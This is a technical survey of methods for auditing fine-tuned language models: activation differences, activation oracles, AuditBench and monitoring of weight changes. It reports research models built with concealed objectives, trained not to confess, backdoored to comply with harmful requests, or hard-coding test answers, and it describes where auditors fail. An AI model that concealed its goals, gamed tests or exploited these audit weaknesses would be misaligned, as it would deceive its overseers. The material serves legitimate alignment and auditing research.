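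The researchers used seven training recipes for each quirk. Some trained the model on documents, others on example conversations or on pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers adjusted the amount of training so that models with the same quirk would show it about equally often when a relevant subject came up. Otherwise, a method might detect the quirk more easily in one model than in another just because it was stronger there.

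Their version of ADL resembles the original, but they averaged activation differences over 10,000 chat exchanges instead of web pages. They tried three layers and steered the model on prompts unrelated to its quirk. A language model that had not been told the quirk then proposed a hypothesis from the steered and unsteered answers, and it could not ask any questions. Another model, which had been told the quirk, rated the hypothesis from 1 to 5.

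The ratings differed widely between recipes, even for the same quirk at about the same strength. No recipe was reliably the easiest or hardest across quirks, models and methods. The cake facts, a standard success for ADL, were generally hard to find here. Reordering the training data changed the cake results very little, so chance in training does not explain the differences between recipes. The source of the data did affect the results, as submarine models trained on newly generated text were generally harder to read than those trained on existing text, although both showed the quirk equally often.

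The team also measured relevant tokens with the logit lens and added a check for false positives that the earlier study lacked. They applied the judge for one quirk to organisms with a different quirk. For example, any "relevant" words that the submarine judge found in the cake model would be false positives, and their rate gives a noise floor. Some organisms scored no higher than this floor.

As in the earlier study, the hypothesis-writing model almost never worked out the quirk when it saw only ordinary, unsteered answers. The main exception was a group of submarine models trained on documents. The team left these out of the main comparison because their quirk was too visible in normal output.

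Having the original model also helped. When scores were above the noise floor, the logit lens and a newer tool, the activation oracle, generally did better with activation differences than with the fine-tuned model's plain activations. For the Italian-food organisms, the oracle scored about the same across training recipes when given plain activations, but its scores varied widely between recipes when given differences. The recipe may therefore affect the trace that subtraction exposes much more than it affects what the model represents about food.

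These experiments used harmless quirks and models of about 1 billion parameters, and the hypothesis-writing model had less information than GPT-5 did in the earlier study. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, but 91% is clearly not a general success rate for ADL on planted quirks.

### Auditing without the original

Activation oracles offer a way to examine a suspect model without subtracting anything. An oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations in ordinary words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by fine-tuning a copy of the original model. Its prompt contains a question, such as whether a text is positive, and a row of placeholder tokens. After the second layer, the researchers add one of the activations under study, v, to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

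h_new = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the activation already there, so the oracle can accept a small activation difference as easily as a full activation.

The oracle learned from about a million training examples to answer questions about hidden instructions given to a chatbot, to classify texts, and to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations it received. Although every training activation came from the original model, the oracle could also interpret activations from fine-tuned versions.

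In the first set of tests, the oracle was given only the suspect model's activations. It identified the secret word of the Taboo models in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On a model that secretly followed encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier method 52%. The auditor needed the original model to train the oracle, but not to examine each suspect model.

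This success probably did not depend entirely on the kind of trace that ADL reads. Nine tenths of the training data for the Taboo models was general chat, which the researchers cite as a precaution against easily readable traces. The prompts also asked for the secret directly, and a model may well represent the word "moon" when asked for its secret but not at the third token of a random web page. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a stricter setup for another tool that puts activations into words. The prompts in that setup never mention the secret or invite the trained behavior, so the information has to come from the activations themselves.

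Karvonen and colleagues also tested the oracle on activation differences, using six models whose training data was half harmful advice and half ordinary chat. They repeated the ADL agent experiment with the oracle in place of Patchscope and steering, and gave the oracle the differences and the fixed question "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" With either method, the agents averaged 2 out of 5, enough to name the subject of the advice and slightly better than the black-box agents. Higher grades may not have been possible, since only one of the six models showed any broad misalignment for the agent to find. The oracle's main advantage here was that it didn't require a search for a steering strength.

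Oracles often give wrong answers and rarely indicate uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes another problem, called text inversion, in which an oracle can reconstruct the nearby text from an activation and answer from that text. The oracle then seems to have found information beyond the text. Text inversion can't explain a correct Taboo answer when the secret word appears nowhere in the text, but it makes many other oracle results hard to interpret.

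In an earlier audit, in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have an objective and conceal it, then asked four human teams to find out what was wrong. The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, the system that rates answers during training. Three teams found it. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, which can be applied to the suspect model's activations without subtracting the original model's. Such an audit can succeed without a trace on unrelated text, because investigators can choose prompts that bring out the objective.

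### The training recipe and the auditor's tools

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tried the same kind of audit on a larger scale, with an AI agent in place of the human teams. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviors, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and skepticism about AI regulation. They planted each behavior with either documents describing it or example conversations, and then trained the model not to confess. The milder version of this second step trained the model on answers that kept the secret, while the harsher one, KTO, also penalized confessions. They used every combination of behavior, planting method and training against confession, which produced 56 models.

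The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat freely with the suspect model and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. This is consistent with the weak black-box results above, because the auditor had ten guesses and some of the behaviors, such as flattery, show up in almost any conversation.

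The agent's success depended heavily on how the model had been trained. Averaged over the tools, the agent found the behavior in 51.3% of runs when the model had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, but in only 22.2% when it had learned from conversations and had the harsher training. Tools that used the model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the milder training, made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with the milder training, and lowered success by three to four percentage points on models with the harsher training.

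The best tool had a second language model write varied openings of text, which the suspect model continued as plain documents, outside the chat format. It did not use the suspect model's internals. With this tool, success rose to 58.0% overall and 86.6% on the easiest group. The researchers note that the method suits models trained on documents. It probably works by getting these models to write something like their training data.

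A related tool had the suspect model write the user's side of a conversation. One model had learned to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and the tools that used its internals did not help the agent discover this. But when the model wrote user messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent investigated further and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations. These messages also contain information about the training data, and the auditor could read them without the original model or any activations. However, the method requires more control over the model than an ordinary chat window gives.

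Agents sometimes failed to use good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers, a sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agent then asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. In other runs, agents had a useful tool and never called it. GPT-5 may have done better with ADL partly because it received the results in its first message, along with guidance on how to interpret them.

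None of the AuditBench tools subtracts the original model's activations, so the benchmark doesn't test ADL. It also doesn't show whether the document-trained models were easier to audit because they had stronger traces. Those models confessed more readily than the conversation-trained models, whose training data included 3,000 ordinary conversations alongside the 3,000 that showed the behavior. Either difference could have made the document-trained models easier to audit.

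## Is the change concentrated in a few directions?

ADL recovers the training subject from a single vector at each token position. This makes it tempting to conclude that narrow fine-tuning mostly pushes a model's activations in one direction, perhaps because LoRA allows only low-rank changes. Neither conclusion follows. Four separate claims are easy to run together here, and each needs its own evidence:

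| Claim | What to measure |
|---|---|
| The mean difference is readable | Whether tools can turn it into words about the training subject |
| The mean difference is large | Its share of the total activation difference |
| The differences span few dimensions | How many directions it takes to account for them |
| The weight update has low rank | How many directions the change in a weight matrix can write to |

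ADL's token lists and steered answers support the claim about readability. They say almost nothing about the other three.

### How a small constant part becomes readable

Take one token position and write each text's activation difference as the mean plus a remainder, δᵢ = δ̄ + εᵢ. Its squared length is

‖δᵢ‖² = ‖δ̄‖² + 2 δ̄ · εᵢ + ‖εᵢ‖²

The remainders sum to zero over all the texts, so the middle term vanishes in the average:

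average of ‖δᵢ‖² = ‖δ̄‖² + average of ‖δᵢ − δ̄‖²

The mean squared difference equals the squared length of the mean difference plus the variance around that mean. In the table, the mean is large if ‖δ̄‖² makes up most of this total.

Readability depends little on how concentrated the change is, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose fine-tuning adds two parts to the activation on every text: a constant part of length 1, and a part of length 3 whose direction varies by text. The squared lengths sum to 1 + 9 = 10, so the constant part makes up only 10% of the total, and the difference on any single web page mostly reflects that page. Averaging over 10,000 independent texts shrinks the varying part to a length of about 0.03 and leaves the constant part at 1, so a tool that reads the average will find the training subject.

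Averaging over 10,000 texts could reveal a much smaller constant part, even one that would be invisible in any single text. At a length of 0.03, the constant part would make up only about 0.01% of the total, but it would be as large as what remains of the varying part after averaging.

ADL can't distinguish these cases, because it rescales the mean difference before reading it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* doesn't report the mean's share of the total, and its results are compatible with either 10% or 90%.

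The paper says that late narrow training "dominates" activation differences, citing the agent's success with the pretrained base model as the reference. But that experiment compared grades, not how far chat training and narrow training each moved the activations. Chat training may well have moved them further than the cake documents did. If so, the experiment is an example of a trace that is readable without being large.

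### One direction dominated, but mostly at the first token

The usual way to look for a few important directions is principal component analysis. It finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. If the first few components account for nearly all the variation, the vectors effectively lie in a space of few dimensions.

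The trace that ADL studies first showed up in a principal component analysis of activation differences on unrelated text. A single direction dominated, but it was largely the difference at the first token, which was enormously long, so its dominance is not direct evidence that the change is concentrated. Many models use the first token as an attention sink, where attention goes when no other token is useful, and give it a far longer activation vector than other tokens. Even a small percentage change in such a vector produces a very long difference.

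Because the analysis uses squared lengths, one such token can outweigh all the others. Suppose the difference has a length of 100 at the first of ten tokens and 3 at each of the other nine. The first token contributes 10,000 to the total, and the other nine contribute 81 between them. One direction then accounts for about 99% of the total, although it describes only one of the ten tokens.

At a fixed start marker, the activation difference is the same for every text, so the mean makes up 100% of it. This would be true after any kind of training, narrow or broad.

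A direction can also rank first while accounting for only a small share of the change. In the earlier example, the constant part has length 1 and the varying part has length 3. If the varying part is spread evenly over 1,000 directions, each contributes 0.009 to the total squared length, while the constant direction contributes 1. That is more than 100 times as much as any other direction, but only 10% of the total. The constant direction appears only if the analysis keeps the mean. Standard principal component analysis subtracts the mean first, which at a single position would remove the constant part completely.

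### Do later tokens share the same push?

For the cake-baking version of Qwen3 1.7B, the researchers also computed the mean difference at each of the first 256 positions, over the same 10,000 texts, and took the cosine similarity between these vectors. Only the vector at the first token pointed in a clearly different direction from the rest. The later vectors soon settled into similar directions.

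This is better evidence for a constant push than the principal component result, because it doesn't depend on one abnormally long vector. It also fits the finding that later positions remain readable, though generally less so. But it doesn't show that the push is large, because cosine similarity ignores length and the averaging has already removed most of the variation between texts. In the invented example, the differences on two individual texts would have a cosine of about 0.1, since the shared part contributes 1 to their dot product and the product of their lengths is 10. Two averages over 10,000 texts each would have a cosine above 0.99.

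In early experiments, the researchers added the cake difference to the original model, which had not been trained on the cake documents. The model began to write "scientific" documents about cake baking, but without the false facts. This suggests that this one direction carries the topic and style of the documents, while the false claims depend on something else that fine-tuning changed. The result also weakens the objection that a fine-tuned model might write about its training subject under any large push, because the original model had no such subject. The researchers gave no numbers, so the evidence is only suggestive.

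*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tests whether the trace depends on these particular directions by blocking them during training, a method called concept ablation fine-tuning. The researchers took the mean differences from the first five positions and retrained three small models on three sets of false facts. At every training step, they removed the part of the middle-layer activation that lay in the space spanned by those five vectors, so the model could not use it to reduce its error. The trace weakened modestly, but a substantial part remained in all three models, and the agent's grades showed an improvement in only one of them.

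The likely explanation is that the models learned to represent the subject along other directions. Their middle-layer activations have over a thousand dimensions, so the models can easily do without five of them. The mean differences therefore describe the direction of the constant shift produced by one training run, and another run can produce a shift in a different direction.

### Does LoRA's low rank cause the trace?

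The trace may be a side effect of low rank, since most of the organisms were trained with LoRA. A low-rank update limits how the model can change, so training might produce a single crude shift toward the topic of cakes.

To test whether LoRA's low rank causes the trace, the researchers retrained Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B on three sets of false facts with full fine-tuning, which doesn't restrict the update's rank. The trace was slightly stronger than with LoRA. In the fully fine-tuned Gemma model, it was so strong that relevant words appeared even without subtracting the original model's activations. So LoRA's low rank can't be the cause. Full fine-tuning may still produce changes of fairly low rank, since it allows a high-rank update but doesn't require one.

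A little algebra shows why the rank matters less than one might expect. Any change ΔW to a weight matrix has a singular value decomposition:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The vectors u₁, u₂ and so on are at right angles to each other, and so are the v's. The singular values σ are positive and run from largest to smallest, and the rank is the number of terms. When an activation a enters the layer, the change in the layer's output is

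ΔW a = σ₁(v₁ · a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · a)u₂ + …

Each v determines which inputs cause a change, the matching u gives the direction of the change, and σ sets its strength. If the layer's input activations a are the same before and after training, the average change in its output over many texts is ΔW applied to the average of a. The layer therefore adds a constant shift to the extent that its v's overlap with that average.

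An update's rank limits the directions in which it can change activations, but doesn't determine whether the change is the same on every text. A rank-one update has only one term and changes activations along a single direction. If v₁ · a is 1 on every text, the update adds the same vector every time, and ADL will find it. If v₁ · a is 3 on half of the texts and −3 on the other half, the individual changes are three times as large, but their mean is zero, so ADL won't find them. A full-rank update can also add the same vector on every text, among many other changes.

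### Singular vectors of the weight change

If the leading terms of this decomposition correspond to what a model has learned, an auditor could look for new behavior without choosing any text. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) built a monitoring method on this idea in *Watch the Weights*. In each layer, two matrices write the outputs of the layer's two main parts into the residual activation. For each of these matrices, they subtract the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and decompose the difference. They keep the 20 u vectors with the largest singular values from each matrix, or 40 directions per layer.

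The method then tracks the cosine similarity between the model's activations and each of these directions. It records the range of similarities on ordinary chat and flags any input whose similarity falls outside that range. On models with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests, the method flagged between 93% and 100% of the cases in which the trigger was used, and fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. The models were trained with LoRA, full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback, so this result doesn't depend on LoRA's low rank either.

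The results varied more for models trained to forget a subject, such as the Harry Potter books, where the method detected 36% to 95% of questions about the forgotten material. Steering along the directions also partly restored dangerous knowledge that such training had suppressed in a model called Zephyr-RMU. This is evidence that the directions affect behavior and don't merely correlate with it.

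The leading singular vectors do carry information about what the model learned, but this doesn't show that the whole change lies in a few directions. In a model with 32 layers, the method monitors 1,280 directions, and any one of them can cause an alert. A direction's singular value is also a poor guide to its importance. In one backdoored model that Zhong and Raghunathan examined, the direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix.

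They also ran a principal component analysis of this backdoored model's activations, which separated the triggered prompts when the sample contained 313 of them but not when it contained only 10. A direction that controls whether the model obeys a harmful request can look unimportant in a sample where the trigger is rare, and may not show up at all on web text without the trigger. A pronounced change in the weights may therefore leave no readable mean difference. The hidden backdoors of Petrowitsch and colleagues fit this account, since they were easier to find in the weights than with ADL.

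Broad training also leaves interpretable directions in the weights. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied their method to the broadly trained chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they found directions related to solving mathematical problems, using emoji and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. A direction for mathematics presumably matters mainly on mathematical text, so an average over random web pages would dilute it, whereas the weight change contains it regardless of the text.

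### Sixteen directions for counting months

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, measured something the results above do not: how many directions a fine-tuned model needs in order to behave differently. They studied a small arithmetic skill, asking Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with steps of up to 95 months. Before fine-tuning, the model got 36.3% of the 1,074 questions right.

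The researchers raised accuracy with two kinds of LoRA training. A rank-8 LoRA in layer 3, trained on correct answers, raised it to 71.9%. The other, a rank-1 LoRA in layer 4, was trained to move the model's layer-18 representations of the numbers in the question towards evenly spaced points on circles, a pattern that the model already used imperfectly for addition. This raised accuracy to 73.3% without any training on the answers.

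They then computed the activation difference at layer 18 on the last token of every question and used a singular value decomposition to find the k directions that accounted for most of it. If P is the projection onto those directions, they replaced the original model's activation h with

P h′ + (I − P) h

where h′ comes from the fine-tuned model and I is the identity matrix. The original model thus receives the fine-tuned model's values along k directions and keeps its own values along all the others. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

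| Directions replaced | From the rank-8 LoRA | From the rank-1 LoRA | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.1% | 49.2% | 36.4% |
| 4 | 57.3% | 53.7% | 36.4% |
| 16 | 65.5% | 68.9% | 36.5% |
| 64 | 71.3% | 73.0% | 37.2% |
| Fine-tuned model itself | 71.9% | 73.3% | |

The original model reached 91% and 94% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy with 16 of the 4,096 available directions. It could already answer over a third of the questions, so these figures slightly overstate how much of the improvement the directions recovered, which was 82% and 88%. A single direction recovered half of the improvement from the rank-8 LoRA and about a third of that from the rank-1 LoRA.

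The useful change is confined to a small part of the activation space, at least on these questions. But even the rank-1 LoRA needed many more than one direction. It modified three matrices inside layer 4, with a nonlinear step between them, and the next 14 layers could then respond differently to each question. The rank of the original update is therefore a poor predictor of how many dimensions the differences span by layer 18.

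The change also has to vary from question to question, unlike the constant change that ADL reads. The researchers showed this by replacing the values along the 16 directions with averages over groups of questions. When they grouped questions by the sum of the starting month's number and the number of months to add, the averages worked nearly as well as the exact values, with accuracies of 62.9% for the rank-8 LoRA and 60.5% for the rank-1 LoRA. When they grouped questions only by the number of months to add, accuracy was 38.5% for the rank-8 LoRA, barely better than the original model, and 22.2% for the rank-1 LoRA, much worse than the original. A single average over all questions would discard even more of the information the model needs.

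There is a further warning here for anyone who judges importance by size. The number of months to add explained 73% of the variance in the activation differences for the rank-8 LoRA and 64% for the rank-1 LoRA. The sum explained only 47% and 44%, but it was the sum that carried most of the improvement. (The percentages overlap because the sum depends on the number of months to add.)

Even knowing what the training targeted doesn't reliably identify the directions that matter. The rank-1 LoRA's training was designed to improve the 14-dimensional space containing the circles, and acted on it directly. When Todd and colleagues copied only that part of the fine-tuned activation into the original model, accuracy rose from 36.3% to 37.3%. Most of the benefit came from changes outside that space.

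These experiments used questions from the task itself, and the researchers chose the directions on the same questions they used for testing. The results therefore don't show how many directions separate a cake-baking model from its original on random web pages. A fair comparison of narrow and broad training would use the same unrelated text for both kinds of model and measure the mean's share of the difference and the number of directions needed. For the false-fact organisms, the closest available test removes only the direction of the mean difference and checks whether the model's predictions get worse.

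## Why does narrow training leave a constant bias?

All 40,000 documents in the cake-baking model's training set are about baking cakes. A model that represents baking at every token, whatever the text is about, will predict these documents slightly better than a model that represents it only once a cake has come up. Representing baking makes predictions worse on a web page about shoes, but the training set contains no such pages, so training doesn't penalize it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* proposes that the bias is a form of overfitting to training data that all has the same subject.

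The loss is the cross-entropy, the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.4 gives 0.92. Halfway through a recipe, the original model already gives baking-related words a high probability, so a constant push towards baking reduces the loss only slightly. The push probably helps more at the start of a document, where an opening such as "The secret to" could lead to almost any topic. There, a model biased towards baking will give the right continuation a higher probability.

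"Overfitting" usually means that a model has learned quirks of its training samples and does worse on new samples of the same kind. The cake model's bias should help about as much with a new cake document as with one from training, and do harm only on other subjects. So the model has overfitted to the subject, but not necessarily to individual documents.

The loss depends only on the model's predictions, so a bias that lowers the loss must also change those predictions. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for such changes by comparing the logits of the base and fine-tuned models, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. This comparison finds words about baking for the cake-baking model, and "cats", "kitten" and "furry" for the cat-loving model. The overfitting hypothesis predicts this result, but most other explanations of the trace would too.

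### A toy model of the bias

A toy model, invented for illustration and far simpler than a real network, shows how the shared subject can win out over everything else in the documents. Freeze the original model and let training adjust only a single vector b, which the model adds to its activation at every token of every text. At the start, b is zero. Each training document pulls b in the direction that would most reduce the loss on that document. Write the pull of document i as g + eᵢ, where g is the part that all the documents share and eᵢ is the rest. The average pull of N documents is

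g + (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) / N

One cake document may discuss vanilla and another freezers, so their individual parts eᵢ point in different directions and mostly cancel when averaged. Suppose the shared part g has length 1 and each eᵢ has length 10. Averaged over 40,000 independent documents, the individual part shrinks to 10 / √40,000 = 0.05, while g still has length 1, so training moves b almost exactly along g. ADL similarly averages activation differences over 10,000 web pages, so both training and ADL emphasize what stays the same across texts.

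To see how far b moves, reduce it to a single number and give both kinds of text a quadratic loss:

narrow text: L₁(b) = −g b + ½ h₁ b²

ordinary text: L₂(b) = ½ h₂ b²

On narrow text, a small push towards the subject helps, but a large one overshoots, because even a cake document consists mostly of words like "the" and "of". The original model is already well adapted to ordinary text, so there a push in either direction only hurts. The curvatures h₁ and h₂ set how fast the cost of pushing grows. If the training set contains r units of ordinary text for every unit of narrow text, training minimizes L₁ + r L₂. Setting the derivative to zero gives

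−g + h₁ b + r h₂ b = 0, and so b = g / (h₁ + r h₂)

With g = 1, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 4, the results are:

| Ordinary text per unit of narrow text (r) | Best b | Change in loss on narrow text | Change in loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.50 | +2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | −0.46 | +1.02 |
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| 2 | 0.11 | −0.10 | +0.02 |

In the first row, training makes the model better by 0.5 on narrow text and worse by 2 on ordinary text, because the training data contains no ordinary text. Adding one ordinary document for every ten narrow ones cuts the damage roughly in half and reduces the gain only slightly. Traces in real models also shrink when researchers mix in ordinary text or train on fewer documents. In the toy model, using fewer documents would correspond to stopping before b reaches its best value.

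The toy model has only one adjustable vector, instead of a real model's millions of weights in many layers, and it can't store a particular false claim about oven temperatures. Most importantly, it can't learn to detect context, as a real model can. A real model that added b only to text about baking would get the full gain of 0.5 without doing worse on ordinary text, so with mixed training data it has a better option than the compromise in the table. With purely narrow data, detecting context neither helps nor hurts, so the toy model can't explain why training would produce a constant push rather than one limited to text about baking.

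### Why the push reaches unrelated text

Part of the answer lies in how gradient descent changes a weight matrix. If a layer receives the activation a, and the loss pulls the layer's output in direction g, one training step adds ηgaᵀ to the matrix, where η is the step size. Over N documents with the same pull, the change adds up to

ΔW = ηN g āᵀ

where ā is the average input over the training documents. When the layer later receives an activation a′ from some other text, the change in its output is

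ΔW a′ = ηN (ā · a′) g

Every text gets a push in the same direction, g, and the strength of the push depends on how similar the text's activation is to the average training activation. Suppose the first entry of the activation is active on all English text and the second only on text about baking. Cake documents give (3, 2), and a web page about shoes gives (3, 0). The dot product with the cake average is 9 + 4 = 13 for a cake document and 9 for the web page, so the web page gets a push 69% as strong. The matrix has no constant term, but the entry that is active on all text acts like one. If the training set included web pages, training could cancel the first entry's contribution so that the push came only from the second, but nothing in a training set of only cake documents favors that change.

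Theory also helps explain why networks learn constants first. A network that ignores its input can still learn the best fixed answer, such as the overall frequency of each category. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) shows mathematically that linear networks with a bias term, a constant they can adjust directly, always learn these average output statistics before anything else. In experiments, more complex networks went through the same early stage, as did people learning a task with hierarchical categories. Networks without bias terms can also learn the constant from correlations among the inputs, which play the same role as the entry that is active on all English text. Networks normally go on to learn answers that depend on the input. In narrow fine-tuning, however, the documents all require much the same shift, so later training should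 do little to undo the constant. The theory describes networks learning a task from the start, so applying it to a language model that is already trained is an extrapolation.

The closest direct evidence comes from *A balloon effect* (Kim and Choi, 2026). Kim and Choi fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on answers that name a favorite animal, and compared each model with a control trained the same way on neutral answers. When the animal-trained models wrote lists of numbers, the token whose probability rose most relative to the control, out of about 150,000, was typically the first piece of the animal's name, such as "ch" for chub or "qu" for quoll. That piece ranked among the top three tokens in Qwen and the top four in Llama.

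The strength of the push depended on context, as expected from the formula for ΔW a′. Kim and Choi took 29 contexts that did not occur in training and used the model before fine-tuning to measure how similar each was to the training context, which ended in words like "favorite animal is the". Fine-tuning tended to raise the log-probability of the name more in contexts that were more similar, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94 in the two models. The increase was 9.0 in a context about a feared animal, 4.9 inside number lists and 2.7 after "The capital of France is". Even an increase of 2.7 makes the name about 15 times as likely as before.

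They also traced the push to individual neurons. In the late layers, each neuron's output had turned towards the name roughly in proportion to its activity in the training context (correlations of 0.43 to 0.57). The part of the neurons' activation that was the same at every position produced 91% to 99% of the push, so the weight change acted mostly as a constant bias. This share presumably applies to positions within the lists, since the push was over three times as strong for the feared animal as for the capital of France.

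Models trained to like an animal, to dislike it or only to mention it all promoted its name about equally, whether the context was about liking or disliking. A rule that adds the same g wherever the input looks familiar would produce this pattern.

Kim and Choi studied a narrower change than the one ADL reads, though. Their chub model promoted a piece of the word "chub", while "fish" ranked only 2,588th, whereas ADL's list for the cat-loving model included "tiger" and "kitty" as well as "cat". In Qwen, the cosine between the training signal and the name's row of the unembedding matrix was 0.81 at layer 36 but only 0.04 at layer 20. ADL reads the middle layer, which in this model would be layer 18. The same update rule applies to weight matrices at any depth, so it could also produce a broader push towards a subject in the middle of the network, but these experiments don't show that it does.

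### Removing the bias and measuring the loss

If the overfitting hypothesis is right, removing the bias from a fine-tuned model should make the model worse at predicting its training documents and better at predicting ordinary text. In the toy model with r = 0, removing the bias would raise the loss by 0.5 on narrow text and lower it by 2 on ordinary text.

To test this on real models, the researchers behind *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* ran the original and fine-tuned models side by side on the same text. At every token, they replaced part of the fine-tuned model's middle-layer activation h′ with the matching part of the original model's activation h:

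h̃ = P h + (I − P) h′, where P = δ̄ δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

This is the swap from the month-counting experiment in reverse, with P now projecting onto the single direction of δ̄. The fine-tuned model receives the original model's value along δ̄, keeps its own values along every direction at right angles to it, and continues from h̃. If L(D) is the usual loss on a set of texts D, and L(D; h′ → h̃) is the loss with the replacement, the causal effect is

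Δ(D) = L(D; h′ → h̃) − L(D)

A positive effect means that the model got worse without its bias, and a negative effect means that it got better.

In two dimensions, suppose the mean difference is δ̄ = (2, 0), so that P keeps the first entry of a vector and sets the second to zero. At some token, the original model has h = (1, 4) and the fine-tuned model has h′ = (3.5, 5). Then P h = (1, 0), (I − P) h′ = (0, 5), and the new activation is h̃ = (1, 5). Fine-tuning changed the first entry from 1 to 3.5 and the second from 4 to 5. The replacement returns the first entry to 1 and leaves the second at 5.

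The researchers ran this test on Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, using mean differences from several token positions, and averaged the results over three sets of false facts. The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models. The loss on ordinary text fell in Qwen and Llama, as predicted, but rose slightly in Gemma.

Any interference with a model's activations might raise the loss, so the test needs a baseline. The researchers ran the original model on chat data, picked two token positions at random and used the difference between their activations as the direction to replace. Both activations come from the model's own computation, so their difference probably lies along directions the model uses. A purely random direction would be a weaker baseline. In a space with 2,000 dimensions, it typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given direction that the later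 layers use. Replacing the activation along it would do almost nothing, and the mean difference would look important by comparison whatever it contained. The average effect of 64 activation differences was generally close to zero, and purely random vectors had even smaller effects.

Gemma was again the exception. Its baseline effects were larger, and its loss on ordinary text rose only slightly, by about as much as the baseline. The researchers attribute this to how far fine-tuning had moved Gemma's representations. If the two models represent things quite differently, putting one model's values into the other is disruptive along any direction and can hide a benefit from removing the bias. The larger baseline supports this explanation, but Gemma's result on ordinary text is still inconclusive. On the fine-tuning documents, Gemma's loss rose by far more than the baseline.

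The baseline controls for whether the later layers use a direction, but not for how far the two models differ along it. The mean difference is by construction a direction in which fine-tuning consistently moved the activations. The models may hardly differ along the baseline direction, which is the difference between two random chat tokens, and in that case the replacement changes little. A stricter baseline would use other directions along which fine-tuning caused an equally large change.

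The replacement also removes more than a constant. In the two-dimensional example, the mean difference is 2, but the fine-tuned model's activation moved by 2.5 at that token, and the test removes all 2.5. The extra 0.5 could depend on the text, and it could be the part that helps with a cake document. The test therefore shows that the total change along this direction is useful on the training documents and, in two models, harmful elsewhere. Subtracting δ̄ at every token would test whether the constant part alone has these effects.

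### How much can a constant hold?

Research on image generators suggests that a constant alone can capture much of what a model learns about a narrow subject. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) examines LoRA updates that taught a generator to draw one of six fictional people. Adding fixed vectors to the original generator's activations for every input recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in drawing the right person. A LoRA of the same size, whose effect can vary with the input, recovered more. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a generator for better images, such a LoRA had no detectable advantage over fixed vectors in three models and did worse in a fourth.

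A constant can evidently encode much of a narrow subject, but not all of it. Adding the cake organisms' mean difference to the original model produced scientific-sounding documents about cakes, but without the false facts. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) also found that some LoRA updates in language models behaved much like a single fixed vector. The image results, however, come from vectors fitted as substitutes for a fine-tuned generator. They show what a constant could do, but the generator's own LoRA may have worked differently.

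### Is it catastrophic forgetting?

The researchers draw their comparison with catastrophic forgetting from the test with the pretrained base model, in which the narrow subject stayed readable despite everything that chat training had changed. Forgetting and the bias probably share a cause. In the toy model, the term r h₂ protects performance on ordinary text, and it is zero when the data is purely narrow. A network that forgets how to translate after training on arithmetic lacks the same protection, because no translation example raises the loss. Removing the bias lowered the loss on ordinary text, so fine-tuning had done some damage there, which could be called mild forgetting.

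But a readable trace doesn't require that the model has lost anything. A model could keep everything it learned in chat training and still have a small bias towards cakes on every text. The cake model still writes a normal joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and the test with the base model did not check whether the effects of chat training had disappeared.

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) gives a mathematical account in which full fine-tuning fits the new task perfectly but can catastrophically forget the old one. In the same account, LoRA can learn the new task and keep the old if a low-rank change can capture the new task and the old task is much more complex. If the traces were simply a symptom of forgetting, LoRA should therefore largely prevent them, but they are clear in models trained with LoRA and only slightly stronger after full fine-tuning.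 The theory also assumes that the signals of the two tasks lie in orthogonal subspaces. That assumption probably fails for the part of the activations that spreads the bias, because cake documents and web pages are written in the same language and have much in common.

### The first token, and the cats

The researchers say it remains unclear what causes the bias and under what conditions it appears. One alternative explanation involves the attention sink at the first token, where almost any change to the weights will produce a large and nearly constant activation difference. On this account, a trace at the first token could be a by-product of the model's architecture, even if it doesn't help reduce the loss.

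That can explain why the difference at the first position is so large, but not why it points towards baking or why later positions are readable too. The first token may still help spread the trace, since every later token can attend to it and copy its information. Restoring the original activation at only the first position and checking whether the later traces remain would show how much they depend on that position.

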